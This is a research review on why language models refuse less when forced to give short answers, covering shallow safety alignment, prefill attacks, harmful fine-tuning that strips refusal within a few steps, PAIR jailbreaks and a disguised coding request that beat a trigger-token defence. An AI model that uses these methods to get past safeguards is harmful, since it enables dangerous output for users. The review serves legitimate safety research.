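# Why language models refuse less when their answers must be short, and whether thinking first restores refusal

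## How a language model refuses, and what a short answer removes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, usually with a sentence that starts with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". But much of the software that runs on these models uses short outputs instead of sentences, such as a letter for an exam tutor, a label for a moderation queue or a number for a web form. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, point out that tasks of this kind push a model towards completing the task and often leave refusal off the list of possible outputs. This raises the questions of what happens to refusal when the reply has no room for it, and whether reasoning before the answer restores it.

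### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The model never goes back to change a token it has already produced. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

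$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The technical term for this is "autoregressive", as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw models into assistants.

Early tokens matter a lot because every later token depends on them. Someone who starts a letter with "I cannot" rarely goes on to do what they've just declined to do, and a model trained on human writing learns that pattern too. The first words of a refusal, called the refusal opening, usually determine the rest of the reply.

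### From a base model to a model that refuses

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

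The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good replies, including refusals of harmful prompts, and train the model to predict those replies token by token. They wrap each conversation in a chat template, described in the book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, whose fixed markers mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The first token of the reply therefore has an exact position, and much of the research on refusal focuses on that position.

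Preference training comes next and works on whole replies. People, or other models, compare two replies to one prompt and mark the better one. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on these comparisons to give any reply a score, and then adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

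$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't specify which tokens of the reply have to change.

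For safety, the preferred reply to a harmful prompt is typically a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the fine-tuned model writes when instructed to refuse, and chooses the latter. A model that has been through all these stages is called an aligned model, and the model it came from is the base model.

Developers now also train models to give safe replies other than outright refusal. OpenAI used to train the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. A reply's reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe reply earns zero however helpful it is. General information without dangerous detail can score well, as can a refusal that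 suggests alternatives, but both take more words than "I'm sorry".

### One request in three forms

Lambert recalls that some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. In the example he prints, the reply starts "I cannot provide instructions" and goes on to discuss harm to living beings. The word "kill" evidently triggered the refusal. Putting this harmless request to such a model in different ways is enough to show how the format affects refusal.

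In the open-ended format, the user asks how to do something the model might refuse to help with. The reply can start with "To", "You", "Sure" or "I", and can be any length. The model can refuse, give a helpful answer with a warning, or respond in many other ways.

Now suppose the user lists four commands, labels them A to D, asks which one stops a process, and tells the model to reply with only the letter. The whole reply is now one token long, so "I", the start of "I cannot", competes with "B", the right answer, for the same position. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measures this competition by taking the leading token of a refusal, such as "I", as a stand-in for refusal and comparing its probability with those of the four letters. If the model outputs a letter, the reply ends there, without a second sentence in which the model could object.

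A model can ignore a written format instruction, but software can enforce a format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes constrained decoding, in which a program works out after every token which tokens the format permits next and lowers the probability of all others to zero. If the format permits only A, B, C and D, then "I" cannot appear, even if the model gave it a probability of 99%. OpenAI apparently saw this problem, because it added a separate refusal field to the response, which a developer's program can check. Its current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, still lists these detectable refusals as a benefit. Constrained decoding doesn't require a way to refuse, so whether a system has one depends on who built it. A forced short output is an answer that an instruction or a program restricts to a letter, a word, a number or a fixed field.

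In the remaining form, the model again answers with a letter, but first writes a chain of thought. Reasoning models write this text before their final answer, and an ordinary chat model can produce something similar on request. The letter may now come hundreds of tokens into the output, and everything in the chain of thought affects its probability. In the Linux case, the model might write that "process" is a computing term and that the question is routine. If a question is dangerous, it might write that instead. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains that a chat model without a chain of thought has to refuse or comply at the point where the prompt ends and the reply begins, while a reasoning model could decide there, anywhere in the chain of thought, or at the transition to the answer.

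The final answer must still be just as short after a chain of thought, however. A model that concludes in its reasoning that it should refuse must either break the required format or answer with a letter.

### Measuring the change that training makes

Claims about where safety training acts need a way to compare two models at a single token position. The standard tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$,

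$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In a vocabulary of just two tokens, "I" and "Sure", an aligned model might start a reply with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model with 50% each. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, and this asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance. If both models give identical probabilities at some later position, the divergence there is zero. Computing the divergence at each position of the same text shows where training has changed the model's predictions and by how much.

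Behaviour needs its own measures. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, sort every reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and then define two rates:

$$\text{harmful-compliance rate}=P(\text{unsafe reply}\mid\text{harmful request})$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless request})$$

Many papers call the share of harmful requests a model complies with the attack success rate. A program that answered every message with "I cannot help with that" would score a perfect zero and be useless, so anyone who reports a safety gain also has to report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Across 21 openly available models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied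 with 11.7% of harmful ones.

A study of Hausa, a West African language, shows that the refusal rate on harmful prompts can reveal little on its own. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of one model, and all five refused all 500 harmful prompts. One version, with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 human-corrected examples, also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and adding preference training cut that to 11%. The original model had the lowest over-refusal rate, 9.6%, but its Hausa was so poor that it was of little use. Using both rates to judge a model therefore still assumes that it can do the task.

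Short answers are also harder to score, because researchers must decide how to count a bare letter. Epifantsev and colleagues count a multiple-choice item as refused only when the most probable token is something other than A, B, C or D, so any letter is a non-refusal. Chen and colleagues count a reply as harmful compliance only if it prefers, ranks or justifies a harmful option more substantially than by giving a bare letter. Both rules are defensible. One letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, which seldom helps anyone do harm much, but giving it shows that the model went along with the question. Because the two rules treat the same answer differently, their rates are not comparable.

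### Activations and directions

Researchers can look for signs of refusal inside a model as well as in its output. Before assigning probabilities to the next token, a model passes each token of the prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in all.

Researchers can search this space for a property such as refusal by comparing averages. They run the model on many prompts that it refuses and many that it answers, average the activations in each group, and subtract the "answers" average from the "refuses" average. The result is a direction that points from answering towards refusing. They can then measure how closely the activations for a new prompt align with this direction, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and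 0 for no relation. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes. If adding it increases refusal and removing it reduces refusal, it is a refusal direction.

The intervention is the more convincing test because a difference between averages reflects everything that differs between the two groups. If the refused prompts also happen to be shorter, the arrow will partly track length. This is a real concern for work on answer formats, since a multiple-choice question differs from an open one in ways unrelated to danger.

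### The argument

Why would a demand for one letter weaken refusal, and why would thinking first repair it? The usual explanation rests on three premises.

1. Safety training acts mainly through refusal openings. It makes "I cannot" and similar phrases very likely at the start of a reply to a harmful request and changes much less after that, a pattern that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call shallow safety alignment.
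2. Forced short outputs skip those openings. In the account that Chen and colleagues give, the model's problem shifts from whether to respond to which option fits best.
3. Deliberation, meaning reasoning before the answer that can change whether the model refuses, restores what the short format took away. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced a way of training models to reason over written safety rules, names the need to respond instantly as one cause of safety failures.

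The premises are consistent with each other, but any one could be false while the others hold. Training might act mostly on the opening words of a response and still make "I", as in "I can't", more probable than any of the answer letters. Refusal might disappear on multiple-choice questions for a reason that has little to do with openings, such as the model treating anything with four options as a quiz. And a chain of thought helps only if the model uses it to consider whether to answer at all, not if it spends 300 tokens comparing option B with option C.

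Refusing a request is also different from recognising that it is harmful. Harm recognition is the model's judgement, internal or stated, that a request is dangerous, and a model may still make that judgement when it doesn't refuse. If a model answers a dangerous question with "B", it may have recognised the danger but had no way to express it in the required format, or the format may have kept it from recognising the danger at all. The output is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Adding an option or field for refusal could be enough in the first case, but in the second the model probably wouldn't use it, because it wouldn't have recognised the danger. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to ask the model separately whether the request is harmful or read its activations.

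## The claim that safety training reaches only the first few tokens

The first premise of the usual account, shallow safety alignment, comes from a June 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues. They call a model shallowly aligned if training changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over "the very first few output tokens", enough to produce a basic refusal. The alternative is deep safety alignment, in which a model can return to refusing after its reply has started badly.

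"Few" isn't a number. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, rewrote the idea as two conditions. Take a harmful request $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a reply, $y_{:t}$. Alignment is shallow if, for any small tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big)<\varepsilon_1 \quad\text{for } t<t_1$$

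$$\big\|p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})-p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\|<\varepsilon_2 \quad\text{for } t>t_2$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ describes the replies in the safety training data. Before $t_1$, the aligned model's predictions match the refusals in that data. After $t_2$, they are almost exactly the base model's. The definition leaves both positions open, so researchers have to measure how few "few" is.

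A model whose safety training reaches only the first few tokens can still look safe. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves every later token with a probability of one, given the tokens before it. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, so the model passes any ordinary test. But if someone supplies the first token, the model produces the rest of the harmful answer.

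### Three different claims

Discussions of shallow alignment often run three claims together:

- The decision to refuse shows first in the opening of the reply.
- The opening causes the rest of the reply.
- The model has no safety knowledge beyond the opening.

These claims need different evidence. Reading a few hundred refusals is enough to show that they start with "I cannot". Researchers can show that the opening has any effect only by changing it and seeing what follows. It is harder still to show that a model doesn't recognize harmful text, because its activations may distinguish harmful text from harmless text even while it continues the harmful text.

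The causal claim also has two parts, that a refusal opening is enough to produce a refusal and that it is necessary for one. The argument about short answers relies mostly on the second, because a short format removes the opening without replacing it.

### The experiments on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, two small open models that each come in a base version and an aligned chat version. Both are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current models. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

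The aligned Llama model started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma model started with "I am unable" on 96.7%. These counts support the claim that refusal appears first in the opening words, but they don't show that those words cause anything, since people also usually turn down a request at the start of their reply.

In the next experiment, the researchers forced the two base models to start their replies with a refusal phrase. The table gives the share of replies that were still harmful.

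| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the base models' replies with a few words of refusal had most of the effect of safety training. The base models must have learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun. This is good evidence that a refusal opening is enough to produce a refusal, at least when the phrase is explicit. After only "I apologize", about one reply in seven was still harmful. But the experiment is weak evidence about what the aligned models had learned, because it shows only that training could succeed by changing a few tokens, not that it did.

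### Where training changed the probabilities

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues needed a fixed text on which to compare them. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working refusals write a harmful answer to each instruction. They then gave both the aligned model and its base model the instruction $x$ and the first part of that answer, $y_{<k}$, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

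$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose only two things can happen at each position, a particular token or anything else. At the start of the reply the token is a refusal word, and the aligned model gives it a probability of 0.95 where the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural, is

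$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65$$

Further into the reply, the aligned model gives some token 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55:

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.55}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.45}\approx 0.005$$

The change at the first token is roughly 500 times as large as a later change of 0.005 nats, which would look like zero on a graph. But the Llama-2 refusal that the paper prints as an example is 325 tokens long, and 324 changes of that size add up to about 1.6 nats, more than half the change at the first token. A steep curve therefore shows where the change per token is largest, but doesn't prove that there is none elsewhere.

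The measurement has two further limits. First, at the twentieth position, the model has 19 tokens of a harmful answer in front of it, so the curve mixes distance from the start with the amount of harmful text so far. A low value there means that the aligned model predicts much as the base model does once a harmful answer has begun, but it is not direct evidence about the twentieth token of a neutral reply. Second, the comparison covers every difference between a chat model and its base model, including the effects of training in tone and helpfulness. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had seen the same fading difference outside safety, so some of the peak may reflect how chat models start any reply.

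The divergence curve supports the claim that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. It is only weak evidence that the model has no safety knowledge after those tokens, because it compares predicted words rather than activations.

### Prefilling as a probe

A prefill, text placed at the start of the model's reply, can also make an aligned model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues gave aligned models the first few tokens of harmful answers and let them continue. Harmful compliance rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2, it was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as shallow alignment predicts.

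This is strong evidence that the opening affects the rest of the reply, but the opening doesn't fully determine it. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the replies fell short of the top harmfulness score, though some of those were probably still somewhat harmful, since a score of 4 didn't count. A safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe reply either. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted late in a refusal could still derail it.

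Prefilling is a flawed test of whether refusal requires a refusal opening, because it both removes that opening and adds text that already complies. If the model then refuses less, either change could be the cause. Forcing the model to answer with a letter removes the opening without adding anything.

Another of the 2024 experiments came closer to separating them. The researchers sampled many replies to each instruction from Llama-2 under different randomness settings, with no prefill, and kept the worst one. On HEx-PHI, 54.9% of these worst replies were harmful. They attribute this to chance, reasoning that if only a few likely tokens at the start prevent a harmful answer, sampling enough replies will eventually produce one without them. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the replies that lacked a refusal opening.

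### Removing refusal in six steps

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The share of its replies on HEx-PHI that were harmful rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

That pattern could be a by-product, so the researchers tested whether protecting the first few tokens would preserve refusal. They fine-tuned on the same harmful data with a penalty for moving away from the original model, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The model gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% with the weak penalty at every position. A strong penalty at every position cut this to 0.5% but also blocked useful learning. A model fine-tuned on school mathematics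 under that penalty scored 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is probably the best evidence in the paper for the causal claim. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could change the model's later tokens almost freely, and the model still refused as long as its opening was preserved. The method also needed a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, without which 29.1% of replies were harmful.

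*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) found the same association with another fine-tuning method. Models whose first few tokens shifted less from the original also kept more of their safety. But a reply that opens with a refusal can still become unsafe. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) forced models that had undergone harmful fine-tuning to start their replies with refusals of various lengths, sampled from the original aligned model. The fine-tuned models could adopt a refusing tone on their own, but often failed to complete a refusal without unsafe content. A safety instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, helped to some extent. Evidently, fine-tuning can damage the ability to finish a refusal, which untouched base models mostly have, without removing the ability to start one.

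### A single trigger token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the opening that matters to one token. They call the first few tokens of an aligned model's refusals "safety trigger tokens". To see which token came first, they collected 72 refusals from each model. For Llama-2, it was "I" in 87.5% of cases and "As" or "It" in the rest. For Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was "I" every time. GPT-4 had checked that every reply in the sample was a refusal, so these figures describe how refusals start, not how often the models refuse.

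Gu and colleagues then used the token as a defence. Their software draws the first token of every reply from this distribution, so that token is nearly always "I", and the model writes the rest. They tested it against PAIR, an automated method that rewrites a harmful request until the model answers it. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The success rate fell from 88% to 6% for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and from 18% to 0% for Llama-2.

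Any fixed first token might help by preventing the model from starting with "Sure". To test this, the researchers forced the neutral word "Hi" instead. Llama-2 stayed at 18%, but Vicuna fell to 46%. Vicuna's drop is about half of its total improvement, although the researchers treat the effect of "Hi" as marginal. A good part of the benefit for Vicuna therefore came from displacing a compliant opening rather than from triggering refusal.

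A model forced to start its answer with "I" can still go on to help. When asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 replied "I'm glad you asked!" and explained. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, forcing "I" barely changed its refusal rate, from 41.2% to 42.4%, though Gemma-2's rose more, from 12.0% to 20.8%. Since the same first token led to refusals of harmful requests and help with harmless ones, the difference must have come from later tokens, which still depended on the request. That counts against the claim that nothing related to safety happens after the opening, if "opening" means one token.

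When Gu and colleagues tested an attack designed to get round their defence, Llama-2 started with "I'm happy to help!" and then refused. In another case, Vicuna received a harmful request in the form of a coding task that demanded only code in return. The defence forced the reply to start with "I", which was meant to trigger a refusal, but Vicuna wrote "I have enhanced the code" and then produced harmful content. The opening words didn't determine whether the model refused in either case. These are single examples, but the second is especially relevant to this report because the researchers blame the task's rigid format.

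In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether promoting a small set of tokens is enough to make a model refuse, and whether refusal depends on those tokens. They compared the aligned and base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the aligned version's replies to harmful requests, and picked the 50 tokens that alignment training had made more probable by the largest average amount. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". They then either raised the scores of these tokens or blocked the tokens completely at every step of a reply. Raising the scores, which multiplied the tokens' odds against all others by about 150, cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens increased compliance only from 33.5% to 41.5%. The same changes to 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

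Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens. Their results clearly show that pushing a model towards refusal words is enough to make it refuse, but there is much less evidence that safe replies need those words. With all 50 words unavailable, harmful compliance rose by just eight percentage points, and it should have risen much more if the words were necessary. The choice of model may partly explain the small rise, though. The paper lists it as Qwen2.5-7B, its name elsewhere for the base version, and a base model has less safety to lose.

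### Tests on newer models

Prefilling still works on more recent models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and again found that longer prefills led to more harmful compliance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) used much longer harmful answers, averaging over 3,500 tokens, and cut them off at various points. The models refused nearly 100% of the requests without a prefill, but below 10% after 25 tokens of prefill. This included gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that changed the subject without using such a phrase would have counted as not refusing.

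How well a prefill works depends heavily on its content. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models and found that at least one prefilled opening worked on each of them. But a generic opening, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", led to harmful answers to only 19.6% of requests on average across six recent models, even though they counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. Some reasoning models also resisted more than others.

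After "Sure", the models usually did not go on to give a harmful answer, even though this generic opening removes the refusal phrase just as thoroughly as a passage from a harmful answer does. The 2024 account would lead one to expect more harmful answers. So for these models, the loss of the usual opening does not fully explain what happens after a longer prefill. Harmful text already in the reply appears to account for much of the effect.

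Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the models' activations at points throughout each reply. It was over 99.5% accurate when they read the activations at a marker inserted partway through the reply, the same marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Inserting the marker could also make a model refuse at that point. The activations still contained information about harm long after the models had stopped refusing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety ends with the opening. But the classifier was trained to find this information, so its accuracy doesn't show that the models use it in ordinary replies.

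Other work questions how shallow safety training is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position, averaged over 200 answers. Across three models, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Even the standard method therefore had some effect well past the first few tokens.

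In models that reason before answering, the divergence extends beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that their divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer on harmful requests, but stayed low on general questions. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before a token that states its decision. The difference between the safety-trained model and its unaligned counterpart spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision rather than at the start of the output, and then faded. Both of these models also differed sharply from the base model from the first token on, because they had learned to delay their decision while the base model answered at once. Divergence from a base model evidently reflects the format of a reply as well as its safety, which is a reason for caution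 about the 2024 curves too.

Shallow alignment therefore results from particular training methods and is not a fixed property of language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models. It warns, however, that this does not show that training changes only style, or that safety is a filter attached at the end.

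Independent researchers can no longer use prefills to test how deep safety goes in some of the most capable models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a prefilled reply. This restriction also closes off one way of getting past refusal.

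### From long replies to short ones

All these experiments allowed the model a full reply, usually a long one, and none required a single-letter answer. Applying their results to short outputs is therefore a less direct inference than it seems.

A one-letter answer occupies only the first position, where safety training has changed the model most. Taken literally, shallow alignment predicts that refusal should be strongest there. So the depth of safety training can't by itself explain why models refuse less. Either the format must also change the probabilities at the first position, or software must exclude "I" altogether. In the second case, the depth of training would make no difference.

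A 2024 finding suggests that answer format and refusal interact in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising conversations. Ten training steps raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 13.6% with the first task and 22.1% with the second. More than 600 steps raised it only a little further, to 14.9% and 25.5%. They hypothesise that the chat model had learned to start harmless replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the task data started directly with the answer. Learning to drop these phrases would have required large changes to the first few tokens, which also weakened the refusals that start there. When the researchers made the early steps smaller by raising the learning rate gradually, harmful compliance after full training was only 3.3% and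 3.8%, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But this model learned the direct-answer format through training, whereas a user who asks for "only the letter" doesn't change the model's weights.

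## Why training settles on the opening, and whether it can be made to go deeper

Safety training ends up shallow even though developers train on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, and the training formulas give the first few tokens no special weight. Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration on the opening to the replies that models learn from, while Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the mathematics of learning from those replies.

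### The replies a model learns from

Supervised fine-tuning data almost never includes examples of stopping partway through a dangerous answer, because someone asked to write a good refusal would refuse from the start. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this refusal position bias. They gave two Llama-3 chat models 800 harmful queries, disguised in various ways. The 8B model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70B model, the counts were 441 and two.

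A model that can refuse only at the start has to decide from the request alone, which may not contain enough information. The purpose of a half-written program, for example, may become clear only as the model completes it.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill this gap, because the model learns from replies it writes itself, including bad ones. But a model that has already learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a reply that starts harmfully. If one reply in 1,000 starts that way, 10,000 training replies provide about ten chances to penalise what comes next. Qi and colleagues argue that such a model receives hardly any penalty for being unsafe later in a reply.

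Rewards and penalties act only on what a model actually produces, and *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that this limit can also make it harder for models to learn harmful behaviour. In one training environment, two 7B base models learned such behaviour, while chat models of the same size learned little or none of it. The paper's explanation is that safety training had made harmful replies so rare that reinforcement learning had little to strengthen.

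### Base models refuse too

A model has less to learn from training if it can already refuse. Base models continue a refusal that someone has started for them, and some also start one unaided. In an informal experiment, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The test counted only replies that opened with a common refusal phrase, so it may have missed some refusals.

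The prompts present each request as a message to an assistant, and a model trained to predict text may well predict that an assistant would refuse. Refusals like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are also common on the internet.

Another possibility is contamination, since Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT and their training data may include chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1's data predates ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the requests. Unlike the newer models' refusals, its refusals were short and blunt, and some amounted to saying that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused only 13%.

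In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations made the base model refuse more often, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. For these two models, safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear, because the base model still refused after the direction was removed. Results from three small models can't show how general this is, but they make it plausible that safety training often only needs to make a kind of reply the base model already gives more likely.

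### Why later tokens teach the model less

Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument. It starts from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to carry on in whatever way a text has begun. In its strict form, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token of a reply a probability of nearly one:

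$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{:t})>1-\epsilon \quad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

The researchers assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the safety training data.

The next step concerns how probabilities respond to training. A model first gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The softmax Jacobian is the table of numbers for how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly. Written as a matrix, it is

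$$A=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

Its overall size, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so the trace of $A^2$ can't exceed the trace of $A$. If the model gives the actual next token $y$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

$$\|A\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(A^2)\le\operatorname{tr}(A)=1-\sum_i p_i^2\le 1-p_y^2<2\epsilon$$

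When the model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes to the logits therefore barely move the probabilities.

Training doesn't change logits directly. It changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, which determine the logits. By the chain rule, the effect of the parameters on the probabilities is the Jacobian times the effect of the parameters on the logits. If $C$ is an upper limit on the size of the latter, then at late positions

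$$\|\nabla_\theta p\|_F<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The training loss for one token is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$. Each late token therefore contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the update, which is small if $\epsilon$ is small, while early tokens have no such limit.

For the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p_y-1$. Suppose a base model gives "I", the first token of a refusal, a probability of 0.05. The gradient then has a size of 0.95. If the model gives the correct token after "I cannot help with" a probability of 0.98, the gradient there has a size of only 0.02, so training pushes on the first token's logit nearly 50 times as hard as on the later one's.

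The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimisation. Late tokens of the rejected harmful answer are also highly predictable from the earlier ones, so the loss has little effect on the model's predictions for them. Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many training steps. One update leaves the late predictions almost unchanged, so the next update is almost as weak there, and so on.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which gradients concentrate on some positions and the training signal weakens as the reply goes on.

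### Testing the assumption

The proof requires the probabilities of later tokens to be close to one, but Lyu and colleagues measured much lower values. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each token in these responses. The average probability rose steeply after the first few positions, then levelled off at values the paper describes as "around 0.5".

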